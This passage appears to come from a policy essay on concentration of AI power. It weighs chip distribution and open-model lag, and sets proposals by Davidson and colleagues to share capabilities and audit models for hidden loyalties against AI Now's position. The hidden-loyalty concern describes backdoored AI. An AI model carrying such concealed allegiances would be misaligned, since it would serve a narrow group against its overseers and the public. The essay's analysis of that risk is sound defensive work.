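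Market data are directly relevant to exclusive access. Open models trail the frontier by only months, which is reassuring while progress is steady. But if AI tripled the speed of research, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old speed. The distribution of chips may matter more, because it determines how many copies of a model a group can run. A group that rents 16 chips can run Kimi K3, but OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

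Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities among several institutions, audit models for hidden loyalties, and stop any one person from directing them without oversight. AI Now could support most of this without changing its view of the companies. But it would have to take seriously the possibility of systems far more capable than those it described in 2025. It would also have to worry about governments as much as about Amazon, because moving control of compute from a few chief executives to one president would not solve the problem that Davidson and colleagues describe.
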